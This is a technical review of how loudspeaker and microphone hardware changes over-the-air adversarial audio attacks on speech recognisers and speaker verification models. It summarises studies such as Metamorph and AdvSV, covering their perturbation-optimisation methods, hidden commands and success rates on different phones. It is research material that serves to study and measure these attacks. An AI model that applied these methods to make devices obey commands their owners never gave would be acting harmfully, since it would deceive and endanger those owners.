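# How the choice of loudspeaker and microphone changes over-the-air audio attacks

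## How loudspeakers and microphones change a sound before a model receives it

An over-the-air audio attack is a sound played through a loudspeaker to make the speech or audio model in a nearby device make a mistake or carry out a command the device's owner never gave. The model may be a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, or a speaker verification system, which decides whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. Audio-language models, which take sound as input and reply in words, are a newer target. In a digital attack, the attacker feeds the audio file directly to the model. In an over-the-air attack, the audio first passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, each of which changes it.

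Four kinds of attack recur in the research. An adversarial example is an ordinary recording plus a perturbation, a faint sound that the attacker computes to make the model give a wrong or chosen output. A backdoor trigger is a sound that the attacker has paired with a chosen output in the model's training data, so that the trained model gives that output whenever the sound occurs. In a replay attack, someone plays a recording of a person's voice to a verification system to pass as that person. A hidden command is a sound that a speech recogniser transcribes as an instruction but that people cannot hear or do not recognise as speech. Some hidden commands are ultrasound, which the microphone's non-linearity shifts down into the audible range.

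*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of speaker verification, divides an over-the-air attack into the algorithm that generates the perturbation, the loudspeaker, the microphone and the environment. Because device designs differ, the same attack file can produce noticeably different signals on two phones, and ordinary speech changes too. If researchers swap phones and get a different result, they can attribute it to the hardware only if the room, distance, volume and model stayed the same.

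### From file to model

The journey starts with a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech. An amplifier and a loudspeaker turn them into air pressure. The pressure wave crosses the room, partly in a straight line and partly by way of walls and furniture. A microphone turns what arrives into a voltage and a converter samples that voltage. The device's software usually adjusts the samples before the model gets them. Leaving that software aside for the moment, the whole path fits in one line:

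$$y = h_{\text{mic}} * h_{\text{room}} * g(x) + n$$

Here $x$ is the file and $y$ the recording. The function $g$ covers everything the loudspeaker does to the signal, distortion included. The term $h_{\text{room}}$ is the room's impulse response: the recording that a perfect microphone would make of a very short click, with the direct sound first and a train of echoes after it. The microphone has an impulse response of its own, $h_{\text{mic}}$, and $n$ is noise. The star stands for convolution,

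$$(h * s)(t) = \sum_k h(k)\, s(t-k),$$

which makes each output sample a weighted sum of the present input sample and earlier ones.

The hardware contributes the loudspeaker function $g$, the microphone response $h_{\text{mic}}$ and the part of $n$ that the microphone generates. The room contributes $h_{\text{room}}$, which also changes with distance and angle, and the ambient part of $n$. *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) divides the path in nearly the same way, into device distortion, channel effect and ambient noise.

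When a loudspeaker plays quietly enough to behave linearly, $g$ is one more impulse response, and convolution gives the same result in any order. At each frequency, the effects of the loudspeaker, room and microphone add up in decibels. A 6 dB dip at 3 kHz changes the signal in the same way whether it comes from the loudspeaker or the microphone, so an experimenter cannot tell from a single recording which device caused it. When Chen and colleagues measure rooms with a test tone, the curve they obtain combines the effects of the room and both devices. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to remove the echoes by working in an anechoic chamber, or swap one device and keep everything else fixed.

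Because of noise, a weak loudspeaker response at some frequency has a slightly different effect from an equally weak microphone response. The loudspeaker lowers the signal before noise is added, so the signal becomes weaker relative to both the ambient noise and the microphone's electronic noise. The microphone lowers the signal and the ambient noise together, so the signal becomes weaker relative only to the electronic noise.

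### Frequency response

A device's frequency response is how strongly it passes each frequency, measured in decibels relative to a reference, usually its level at 1 kHz. A difference of 6 dB is a factor of two in amplitude. Phones mostly use MEMS microphones, which are tiny capsules etched in silicon. InvenSense's *Microphone Specifications Explained* (2016), a manufacturer's guide to microphone datasheets, sets the limits of the usable range at the frequencies where output has fallen 3 dB below the reference. Output drops by 6 dB for each halving of frequency below the lower limit, and by 12 dB for each doubling above the upper limit.

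The case around the capsule changes the response again. Android's compatibility definition, which lists what phone makers must or should do to use the operating system, asks for a response within ±3 dB from 100 to 4000 Hz on the recording path meant for voice recognition. From 4000 Hz to 22 kHz, it recommends only that the level stay within ±30 dB of the middle range. Two phones that follow every recommendation could in principle differ by 6 dB at 2 kHz and by up to 60 dB at 6 kHz. A recogniser that takes 16,000 samples per second uses frequencies up to 8 kHz, so half of its input range lies where the specification is loosest. Android has a tighter rule for raw recording, ±10 dB from 100 to 7000 Hz, which Unplugged's *Capture for Unprocessed* reproduces.

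Good phones do much better than these limits. Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts* that the microphones of an iPhone 13 Pro and a Google Pixel 6 both boost frequencies near 2.5 kHz by 2 to 3 dB and emphasise those above 7 kHz, while an iPad's response is roughly flat from 75 to 10,000 Hz. Cheap phones may well deviate further from a flat response.

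Loudspeakers get less attention, and figures for the particular models used in attack experiments are scarce. A small loudspeaker cannot move much air, which limits its bass. The output of a textbook sealed loudspeaker falls by about 12 dB for each halving of frequency below its resonance, and smaller drivers have higher resonances. Chen and colleagues describe their loudspeaker, a HiVi M200MKIII, only as high-end and relatively flat across the audible range. They chose it so that the loudspeaker would not affect the comparison, and they point out that a real attacker can also buy a flat loudspeaker, or measure a poor one and correct for it in advance. The victim's microphone is harder to plan for, since the attacker may not know which phone will pick up the sound.

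### Self-noise and the noise of the room

Every microphone hisses slightly. Its electronics, its moving element and its housing all contribute, as Analog Devices' *Low Self Noise* (2012) explains, and any sound weaker than this self-noise is lost in it. Datasheets state the self-noise indirectly, as a signal-to-noise ratio against a standard 1 kHz tone of 94 dB SPL (sound pressure level, on a scale whose zero is about the faintest audible sound). Subtraction recovers it:

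$$\text{self-noise} = 94\ \text{dB SPL} - \text{signal-to-noise ratio}$$

A microphone's signal-to-noise ratio is normally A-weighted, meaning that frequencies to which the human ear is less sensitive count for less. According to Analog Devices, early MEMS microphones had ratios of 58 to 60 dB, and its own 2012 models reached 65 dB. An application note from Cirrus Logic uses a 65 dB microphone as its general example. Infineon's *IM69D120 High performance digital XENSIV™ MEMS microphone* lists 69 dB for a later microphone.

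| Microphone | Signal-to-noise ratio | Self-noise | Overload point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early MEMS types (Analog Devices) | 58–60 dB | 34–36 dB | not given |
| Worked example (InvenSense) | 62 dB | 32 dB | 120 dB SPL |
| INMP504 (InvenSense) | 65 dB | 29 dB | 120 dB SPL |
| General example (Cirrus Logic) | 65 dB | 29 dB | 126 dB SPL |
| IM69D120 (Infineon) | 69 dB | 25 dB | 120 dB SPL |

The 11 dB difference in self-noise between the quietest and noisiest rows matters little in most rooms, because the room is louder than either. Awan and colleagues measured 44 dB in a sound-attenuating booth and between 54.6 and 58.9 dB in three clinic examination rooms with the equipment switched on. Those readings use C-weighting, which counts low rumble that A-weighting mostly ignores, so they overstate the gap to the datasheet figures. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter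 (2019) tested an attack in an anechoic chamber, and even there the A-weighted noise floor was 36 dB. Self-noise can determine whether an attack works when the sound is faint and the place is very quiet. In an office, a difference of a few decibels between two datasheets is a poor explanation for an attack that works on one phone and fails on another.

### Clipping and other distortion

Non-linear distortion adds new frequencies to a sound, while filtering only changes the balance among those already present. When a pure tone goes into an overdriven microphone or loudspeaker, the output also contains harmonics at multiples of the tone's frequency. Total harmonic distortion expresses their strength as a percentage of the tone. InvenSense's rule of thumb is that this percentage triples for every 10 dB increase in level. It rises much faster near the microphone's limit, going from 1% at 122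 dB SPL to 10% at 126 dB SPL in the Cirrus Logic example. Manufacturers call the sound level at which distortion reaches 10% the acoustic overload point. Above it, the microphone clips, which flattens the peaks of the waveform.

Speech is much quieter than that, typically 65 to 70 dB at 30 cm, the range that Awan and colleagues take as normal. But a finished phone can overload at a much lower level than its capsule. Android recommends that a 1 kHz tone at 90 dB SPL register an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of about 2,500 on a 16-bit scale whose maximum is 32,767. Such a tone peaks at about 3,500, some 19 dB below the maximum, so the recording would clip at around 109 dB SPL. The recommendation for accurate tracking of loudness covers only 72 to 102 dB SPL. Some phones fall short of that. *GRC-Sensing* (2018), a study of noise mapping with smartphones, tested four inexpensive handsets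 and found that all four lost linearity above 75 dB. The four also differed somewhat from one another, even though they were the same model. Capsules alone vary in sensitivity by ±1 to ±3 dB within a product line, according to InvenSense.

Szurley and Kolter played adversarial examples through a Polk S20 loudspeaker to a calibrated measurement microphone in the anechoic chamber, starting with the two close together and then moving them apart. At the closest positions, the recording clipped and the recogniser's output was far from the target phrase. As the distance grew and the level fell, the output came closer to it. Clipping easily removes a perturbation because the perturbation is added to the speech, and the sum can exceed the largest value the recorder can store. If that value is 1, a speech sample of 0.99 plus a perturbation of 0.03 should give 1.02, but the recorder stores 1, which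 preserves the speech and loses two thirds of the perturbation. Where the speech alone exceeds 1, the whole perturbation is lost.

The experiment had only three tests at each level, and distance changed along with loudness. However, the chamber suppressed echoes, and Szurley and Kolter report moving the microphone rather than turning up the amplifier, so the loudspeaker's distortion should have stayed about constant. This suggests that the effect came from the recording equipment. If an attacker turns up the volume to overcome noise, the loudspeaker may distort before the recording equipment does.

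### Processing inside the device

A converter turns the microphone's voltage into samples. In many MEMS microphones, the converter is in the same package as the capsule. The samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate. Android requires phones to record the voice recognition path at 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second. A recogniser built for 16,000 samples per second has to reduce that rate, which removes everything above 8 kHz.

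Software then processes the samples. Automatic gain control raises quiet passages and lowers loud ones. Noise suppression estimates which parts of the signal are background and attenuates them. It might remove a perturbation, since an attacker usually wants one to resemble faint background. Devices with several microphones can combine them into an array that favours sound from one direction, which is called beamforming. Each microphone in the array has its own $h_{\text{room}}$, and Analog Devices warns that combining the microphones can raise the overall noise level above that of a single one. Szurley and Kolter acknowledge that their attack does not account for arrays or noise reduction. They expect these steps to weaken it severely but did not measure the effect.

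Which of these steps run depends on the application as well as the phone. Android sorts recordings by purpose, and each manufacturer chooses the processing for each purpose. A configuration for the Nexus 10 tablet, for instance, applies echo cancellation and noise suppression to voice calls and gain control to video recording. For voice recognition, phones must leave noise suppression and gain control off by default. A researcher who records an attack with a phone's ordinary recording app and later feeds the file to a model has therefore tested that phone's microphone, but perhaps not with the processing its voice assistant would apply.

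### Why a perturbation suffers more than speech

In the equation, the same filters act on speech and perturbation, but the perturbation suffers more, first because it is much fainter. As an illustration, suppose that in one frequency band speech reaches the microphone at 65 dB and the perturbation at 35 dB, while the microphone's self-noise is 30 dB. A loudspeaker whose response is 6 dB lower in that band would reduce speech to 59 dB, still well above the noise, and the perturbation to 29 dB, just below it.

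| In one frequency band (illustrative) | Flat loudspeaker | Loudspeaker with a 6 dB dip |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 65 dB, 35 dB above the noise | 59 dB, 29 dB above the noise |
| Perturbation | 35 dB, 5 dB above the noise | 29 dB, 1 dB below the noise |

The speech and the perturbation both lost 6 dB. The speech is still practically as clear as before, but the perturbation is now below the noise. The microphone's real self-noise in any one band would be lower than the datasheet figure, which covers the whole range up to 20 kHz, but room noise would usually more than make up the difference.

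Chen and colleagues confirmed that making a whole adversarial recording louder or softer does not change its transcript, because the recogniser normalises loudness. An uneven frequency response is harder to undo, because it weakens some components of the perturbation relative to others, and the attacker chose those components for their combined effect on one model. Ordinary speech tolerates this better because it carries the same information in many parts of the signal, and developers train recognisers on varied recordings of it. Hiding a perturbation from human listeners may make it more vulnerable to an uneven response. When Szurley and Kolter shaped theirs to stay below the threshold of hearing, most of its energy moved to the higher frequencies, where phone specifications permit the widest differences in response.

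The best-known early case is the targeted attack on DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, in Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They chose ten false transcripts for each of 100 recordings and made DeepSpeech produce every one exactly, using perturbations whose peaks were on average 31 dB below those of the original recording. These attacks were entirely digital. Once played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, the examples "do not remain adversarial". In a purely numerical test in the same paper, random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech was enough to destroy the attacker's transcript, which suggests why the attack failed over the air. Carlini and Wagner expected later work to overcome this obstacle, and by 2020 Chen and colleagues were reporting success above 90% at distances up to 6 m. The 2018 failure is therefore not evidence of what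 attacks can do now.

Much of that progress rests on expectation over transformation, a method that researchers first developed for images. A perturbation computed for the clean file only has to work on that file. With expectation over transformation, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that works on average over many simulated distortions:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(f(h_i * (x+\delta)),\, t\big) + \alpha\,\|\delta\|$$

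Here $f$ is the model, $t$ the output the attacker wants, $L$ a measure of how far the model is from giving it, and each $h_i$ one possible path from loudspeaker to microphone; the last term, with its weight $\alpha$, keeps the perturbation small. Chen and colleagues average across 370 recorded impulse responses and *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) draws on 615, while *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) uses more than 700 simulated rooms. More robust perturbations are also louder. Carlini and Wagner needed one about 10 dB stronger to withstand even artificial noise. Averaging prepares the perturbation only for the variation it includes, which is usually variation between rooms. The Wav2Vec attack varies the walls and the positions of both devices, but represents every loudspeaker and microphone with the same filter, which passes 50 to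 8000 Hz. A recorded impulse response includes the effects of real hardware, but only of the loudspeaker and microphone used to record it.

### Measuring success and ordinary accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker intended. For speech recognition, that result may be an exact phrase. Carlini and Wagner used this standard and counted a single misspelling as failure. Chen and colleagues report this strict figure as the transcript success rate, alongside a character success rate, the share of characters that are correct. The two can differ sharply. In the first version of their attack, the character rate was still about 0.9 at 2 m, where the transcript rate had already collapsed. If each of nine characters independently has a 90% chance of being correct, all nine are correct only 39% of the time. A change of phone that adds a few character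 errors can therefore lower the transcript rate much more than the character rate.

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words in the reference text. The choice of reference matters. Szurley and Kolter compare the output with the attacker's phrase, so zero means a perfect attack. In an untargeted attack, which aims only to garble the transcript, the reference is what the talker really said, and a high rate means success.

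Benign accuracy is how well the model handles unattacked audio that has passed through the same devices. For speech recognition, it is measured by the word error rate on replayed clean speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports this control for 100 English utterances from three talkers, played through a loudspeaker at a fixed volume and recorded on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for the attacked versions, so playback and recording alone cannot account for the errors. Without such a control, a comparison between devices is hard to interpret. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an attack aimed at a chosen phrase succeeds 80% of the time through one phone and 40% through another. If the model transcribes ordinary speech from both phones equally well, something in the second phone interferes with the attack in particular. If the model also gets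 half of all ordinary words wrong through the second phone, that phone just has a bad microphone, which gives its owner no useful protection.

Speaker verification needs different measures, because its output is a yes or a no. The system computes a similarity score between a voice and the enrolled person's, and accepts the voice if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances, in which an impostor gets in, but increases false rejections, in which the system turns away the genuine user. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and a low value on unattacked voices indicates good benign accuracy. For an attack that impersonates someone, the success rate is the share of attack recordings that the system accepts as that person. This rate depends on the threshold, which developers often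 set using clean files. A loudspeaker and microphone can lower the scores of both attack recordings and the genuine user's speech, so a lower success rate may only mean that the system is rejecting more of both.

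## Four phones in an anechoic chamber and an office

In 2020 Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the receiving phone by comparing an iPhone 8, a Samsung Galaxy S7, an HTC A9W and a Google Nexus 5X. In an anechoic chamber, they measured how phones filter sound. They then designed an attack, Metamorph, to withstand that filtering and played it to all four phones in an office.

The phones only recorded the audio. Chen and colleagues transcribed the recordings with DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked, and had full access to the model when they computed the perturbations. DeepSpeech is now obsolete. *Project DeepSpeech*, Mozilla's repository for the open version, carries a notice that the project is discontinued, and Mozilla archived it in June 2025. The success rates below are therefore weak evidence about current voice assistants. The differences between phones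 are more useful, since the same model transcribed all the recordings.

### Measurements without echoes

In the chamber, the HiVi M200MKIII loudspeaker played a tone that swept from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and four phones recorded it from half a metre away. Chen and colleagues analysed the part below 8 kHz, the only range DeepSpeech uses, and found that the four response curves had similar shapes. They attributed this to manufacturers tuning phone microphones for human speech. But every curve also includes the loudspeaker's own response, so any unevenness in it would make the phones look more alike than they are.

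The curves differed in their details. Between 2 and 4 kHz, the response varied by about 6 dB on the iPhone and about 3 dB on the Samsung.

Chen and colleagues then played Carlini and Wagner's attack files in the chamber and got transcripts with wrong characters on every phone. They concluded that the devices' uneven frequency response was enough to break the attack. *Room-Scale Over-the-Air Audio Adversarial Examples*, a short summary of the project by Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, calls this filtering "not extremely strong" compared with the room's, but enough to defeat the earlier files. *ALIF* (2024), a paper on attacking speech platforms, cites Metamorph for the finding that devices and rooms distort sound mainly through uneven frequency response, and adds no new measurement.

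The chamber removed the echoes, but the recordings differed from the files in other ways, including timing. DeepSpeech cuts audio into frames of 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. A recording made over the air starts at an arbitrary moment, so the frame boundaries don't fall where the attacker assumed. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) tested this digitally, with no loudspeaker or microphone. They added less than 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of attack files made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the transcript into the attacker's phrase, rose from zero to as much as 30. Sound travels 2.1 cm in the time of one sample, so moving a phone a few centimetres is enough to shift the frames.

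Chen and colleagues do not report lining up the chamber recordings with the original frames, so timing may have caused some of the failures they attribute to frequency response. They could have separated the two causes by applying each phone's measured frequency response to the attack file on a computer, with the timing unchanged, and checking whether DeepSpeech still produced the command.

Timing probably isn't the whole explanation. Dörr and colleagues also made files that tolerate shifts and played them through a Logitech X530 loudspeaker to a Rode NT-USB microphone 10 cm away. In all four cases the transcript came closer to the target but remained far off. The largest improvement was from an edit distance of 28.0 to 17.6 for a 29-character phrase, and the smallest was from 19.2 to 18.9 for a 22-character phrase.

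*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* roughly compares the two factors on a newer recogniser. With all the simulated distortions in training and no attempt to hide the perturbation, 13% of phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) were wrong. This rose to 20% without the frequency filter and to 55% without random time shifts. The test used one device pair and ten plays per condition, and its filter was too simple to represent the differences between phones. Still, an attack that ignores timing can fail however good the phone's microphone is.

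### What distance adds

Chen and colleagues repeated the sweep with the loudspeaker and a Samsung phone in an office, a corridor and a home. At half a metre, the three curves looked similar because the direct sound was far stronger than the echoes. At 8 m, measured only in the office and the corridor, the echoes were stronger relative to the direct sound and the two curves diverged. The older attack files produced slightly fewer correct characters at half a metre in the office than in the chamber, and they never succeeded at 8 m.

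A phone filters sound in the same way at every distance. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues describe the hardware's effect as "static, predictable and compensable" and the room's effect at long range as highly unpredictable. They decided to compensate for both effects together, at distances where the room's effect did not yet dominate.

### Training against many rooms and devices

The attack starts from expectation over transformation, the averaging method described earlier. It averages over 370 impulse responses from four public collections, recorded in places such as lecture rooms, stairways, corridors and a church, at distances of up to 3 m. None came from the office where Chen and colleagues later tested the attack. A perturbation computed this way usually still worked when played from less than a metre away. At 2 m, about 60% of transcripts were right, and beyond that none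 were.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the perturbation had become too closely fitted to those particular recordings. They sorted the impulse responses into 21 groups by distance, room and device, and trained a second neural network, the discriminator, to identify the group from the features that DeepSpeech extracts. The perturbation then had to produce the command while making the groups hard to tell apart. In outline, the attacker minimises

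$$L = L_{\text{command}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{stability}} - \beta\, L_{\text{group}}$$

$L_{\text{command}}$ measures how far DeepSpeech's output is from the command, averaged over the impulse responses. $L_{\text{group}}$ is the discriminator's error, and its minus sign rewards perturbations that confuse the discriminator. $L_{\text{stability}}$ penalises a perturbation if a little added noise changes the recognised characters. Chen and colleagues added it after noticing that DeepSpeech could give a character a likelihood of 0.9 before playback and 0.1 afterwards. The weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms.

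The four collections used different recording equipment, so when the device changes in this data, the room usually changes too. The discriminator therefore penalises traces of a whole recording set-up, and its benefit cannot be separated into the effects of device and room. Impulse responses describe only linear filtering, so the training did not prepare the perturbation for a phone that clips the sound or suppresses part of it as background noise.

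With a clear path between loudspeaker and phone, this stronger version succeeded every time at distances up to 5 m, 90% of the time at 6 m and 50% at 8 m. Chen and colleagues also made a quality version that is harder for people to notice. Its perturbation resembles music or another everyday sound and alters fewer parts of the recording. It succeeded more than 90% of the time up to 3 m, 50% at 5 m and 5% at 8 m.

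### The same attack on four phones

To compare phones, Chen and colleagues kept the loudspeaker in place and swapped the receiving phone. They tested the quality version at 3 m and the stronger version at 5 m, distances at which each had worked well. The rates are approximate.

| Phone | Quality version, 3 m: characters correct | Quality version, 3 m: whole transcripts correct | Stronger version, 5 m: whole transcripts correct |
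|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 8 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Samsung Galaxy S7 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| HTC A9W | about 90% | about 90% | about 100% |
| Nexus 5X | about 80% | 50% | about 65% |

Only the phone changes within each column, so the table is good evidence that the receiving device can determine whether an attack works. The stronger version did better on the HTC and the Nexus even though it was played from two metres farther away, so the improvement at equal distance was probably larger than the table shows.

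Swapping the phone had about as much effect as adding a few metres of distance. Replacing the iPhone with the Nexus at 3 m lowered the quality version's success to 50%, the same rate as in the distance test at 5 m. The swap lowered the stronger version's success more than moving from 5 m to 6 m did, but less than moving to 8 m. Position in the office mattered at least as much when a wall or a wooden partition blocked the direct path. The stronger version then exceeded 85% at 11 of 20 positions, but in one corner even the character success rate fell to 46%.

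The table also shows that the main results do not hold for every phone. The claim that the stronger version "never failed" up to 5 m cannot describe an average over all four phones, because the Nexus reached only about 65% at that distance. Even if the other three had reached 100%, the average would have been about 91%. The headline rate is therefore not a reliable measure of the risk to a cheap phone.

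### Characters and whole transcripts

On the Nexus, the share of correct characters was about 20 percentage points lower than on the iPhone, while the share of correct transcripts was 50 points lower. The gap is wider for transcripts because every character has to be right, and it depends on the length of the command. With independent errors, a command of $n$ characters succeeds with probability $p^n$, where $p$ is the share of correct characters. For two of the study's own commands, this gives:

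| Characters correct | "restart" (7 characters) | "clear all appointments on calendar" (34 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 71% |
| 95% | 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 21% | less than 0.1% |

If a phone lowered the character rate from 99% to 95%, the attacker's success rate would fall by 23 percentage points on the short command and 54 on the long one. The relationship was similarly steep in the over-the-air Wav2Vec test, where 40% of attempts gave the exact phrase when 3% of phonemes were wrong, and none did when 13% were wrong.

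The real errors were not independent, however. If they had been, 80% character accuracy on the Nexus would have produced a perfect transcript of even the shortest command in the study only 21% of the time, yet half of all Nexus transcripts were perfect. If every attempt counts equally, the other half must have had about 60% of their characters right, so the Nexus produced a mixture of perfect transcripts and badly garbled ones. On the HTC, about 90% of characters were correct and about 90% of transcripts were perfect, so the stricter measure exaggerated very little there.

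Such a mixture could arise if some commands always worked and others never did. Chen and colleagues do not report the phone results by command, but in a separate test, success fell as they fit more characters into the same length of audio. Long commands may therefore account for many of the failures on the Nexus. If so, a different list of commands would have produced a different gap between the phones.

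### Why the Nexus did worse

Chen and colleagues write that the low rate was "probably due to the inferior hardware components" of the Nexus, the cheapest of the four. Success does roughly follow price, but a cheap phone may differ from an expensive one in frequency response, self-noise, distortion and software all at once, and four phones are too few to separate their effects.

Frequency response is the only property measured, and the reported figures do not support a simple explanation. The iPhone's response varied twice as much as the Samsung's between 2 and 4 kHz, but the attack worked equally well on both. Both success rates were close to 100%, so a small disadvantage for the iPhone would not have been visible. The comparison shows that the attack can tolerate 6 dB of variation in that band. The Nexus may have had a larger dip there or an uneven response elsewhere.

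Noise is another possible cause, and Chen and colleagues tested the attack against it at the same distances. They played the attack at 75 dB SPL while a music clip raised the background from 35 to 50 dB SPL. The stronger version's success rate stayed high throughout, while the quality version's fell to 85% with the background at 45 dB and to about 60% at 50 dB. On the Nexus, however, even the stronger version failed about a third of the time. For self-noise to explain this, the phone's would probably need to be louder than the 50 dB music, but even early MEMS capsules produce only about 36 dB. The comparison is only approximate because hiss and music cover different frequencies, but it makes self-noise an unlikely main cause.

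When Chen and colleagues mixed noise into the files digitally, human voices did more harm than music or engine noise. None of the three did much damage above a signal-to-noise ratio of 26 dB according to their paper, or 22 dB according to their summary.

A separate test used lower volumes in a room with about 35 dB of background noise. Nearly every attempt succeeded at 65 and 75 dB. At 55 dB, the stronger version succeeded about 90% of the time and the quality version 82%. Both success rates were low at 45 dB. The quality version did better at 20 dB above ordinary room noise than at 25 dB above music.

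Distortion is harder to rule out. An attack at 75 dB SPL is far below the overload point of a typical microphone capsule, but the cheap handsets in the noise-mapping study described earlier stopped responding linearly at about that level. If the Nexus had the same fault, a quieter attack might have worked better on it. Chen and colleagues did not report the volume test results for each phone. They also did not say which recording app they used or whether noise suppression was switched off, so the comparison covers each phone's software as well as its microphone.

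Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control with ordinary speech on the four phones, so the Nexus may have recorded all speech badly.

DeepSpeech does not always transcribe ordinary speech accurately. When Dörr and colleagues replayed unaltered speech over 10 cm, the average edit distance from the correct text was 15.7 for a phrase of 28 characters and 24.0 for one of 51. A perturbation trained to survive playback might even remain more recognizable than ordinary speech when played through a poor phone. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes the missing kind of control, but reports a single figure for its smartphone recordings and leaves a wider comparison of devices to future work.

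The study played every attack through the same HiVi loudspeaker, so it did not test how the choice of loudspeaker affects the attack. An attacker can often choose a loudspeaker with a flat frequency response, but Chen and colleagues also consider one who takes over a car's loudspeaker or an Amazon Echo already in the room. They did not test whether correcting for such a device during training would make up for its poorer sound.

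## Three loudspeakers crossed with three phones in speaker verification

Chen and colleagues compared four phones but used only one loudspeaker. In *AdvSV*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) played attacks on speaker verification through three loudspeakers and recorded each attack on three phones, giving nine device pairs. Part of the same group later repeated the experiment with different speech and fainter perturbations, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* presents the resulting dataset, AdvSV 2.0.

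### Nine pairs in a soundproof studio

The loudspeakers cost about $300, $90 and $50. The phones were an iOS model at about $900 and two Android models at about $750 and $310. Wang and colleagues placed each phone 0.3 m from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio. At that distance the direct sound is much louder than the echoes, so most of the difference between loudspeaker-phone pairs should come from the hardware.

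Two omissions weaken the comparison of loudspeakers. Neither paper reports the playback volume, so one loudspeaker may have played louder than another. Both papers also give the angle between microphone and loudspeaker as 90 degrees without explaining how it was measured. If the phone lay to one side of the loudspeaker, it received less treble than it would have in front, and the loss varies between loudspeakers.

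The attacks targeted four verification models: ECAPA, ResNet, XVec and RawNet. Each is a neural network $f$ that turns a recording into a list of numbers describing the voice. The score that the system checks against its threshold is the cosine similarity between the list for a new recording $x$ and the list for the enrolled person's recording $e$:

$$\text{score}(x, e) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(e)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(e)\|}$$

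On unplayed files, the four models had equal error rates between 0.92% and 2.04%.

Each attack starts with one person's recording and adds a perturbation to make the system accept it as somebody else's. Wang and colleagues computed the perturbations with projected gradient descent, which at every step works out whether raising or lowering each audio sample would increase the score, and moves the sample slightly in that direction. The single-model attack took 20 such steps on one model. The ensemble attack worked on three models in turn until all three accepted the audio as the other person's, and the fourth model was then the target of a transfer attack. Each version produced 4,368 attack files for each choice of model or models. The group recorded every file on all nine loudspeaker-phone pairs, making 314,496 recordings in total.

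### Separating the phone from the loudspeaker

The ensemble transfer attack on XVec left plenty of room for the devices to make a difference. When XVec received the files directly, 79.5% of the attacks succeeded. After playback, Wang and colleagues measured these success rates (the averages are added here):

| Loudspeaker | $900 iOS phone | $750 Android phone | $310 Android phone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
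| $300 | 71.4% | 68.5% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| $90 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| $50 | 66.9% | 67.4% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Average | 70.1% | 69.1% | 60.4% | 66.5% |

Every phone recorded every loudspeaker, so the column averages compare the phones on equal terms, and the row averages the loudspeakers. Before rounding, the phone averages differ by up to 9.6 percentage points and the loudspeaker averages by up to 5.2. The cheapest phone and the cheapest loudspeaker account for most of these differences. The two more expensive phones are only one point apart, and the $90 loudspeaker did slightly better than the $300 one.

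A poor loudspeaker and a poor phone could do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. If the two effects just add up, the expected rate for a pair is

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{row average} + \text{column average} - \text{overall average}$$

For the cheapest pair, this gives 63.3 + 60.4 − 66.5 = 57.2%, and the observed rate is 55.5%. All nine rates are within 1.9 points of their expected values. With 4,368 attempts, each rate has a sampling uncertainty of about ±1.4 points, or somewhat more because many attempts share the same talkers. The loudspeaker and phone effects in this table are therefore very nearly additive.

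The other attacks show that the pairing of loudspeaker and phone also matters a little. AdvSV contains twelve transfer attacks against ECAPA, ResNet and XVec. With the $300 loudspeaker, the $900 phone gave a higher success rate than the $750 phone in all twelve. With the $50 loudspeaker, it gave a lower rate in nine and the same rate in one. Most of these gaps were a few points, but they are too consistent to be sampling noise. One possible reason is that the $50 loudspeaker and the $900 phone are weak at the same frequencies. Wang and colleagues did not measure any device's frequency response, so there is no way to check this.

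The larger effect of the phone on XVec does not carry over to every model. Applying the same calculation to the ensemble transfer attack on each of the four gives:

| Target model | Success with the file | Average over nine pairs | Largest difference between phones | Largest difference between loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 86.0% | 75.4% | 11.7 points | 5.0 points |
| XVec | 79.5% | 66.5% | 9.6 points | 5.2 points |
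| ResNet | 62.5% | 55.5% | 3.8 points | 3.6 points |
| ECAPA | 62.3% | 51.8% | 2.6 points | 4.6 points |

The choice of loudspeaker made a difference of roughly 4 to 5 points for every target model. The choice of phone made a difference of 2.6 to 11.7 points, and on ECAPA it mattered less than the loudspeaker. In an experiment with only one model, either device could therefore have appeared to matter more, depending on the model.

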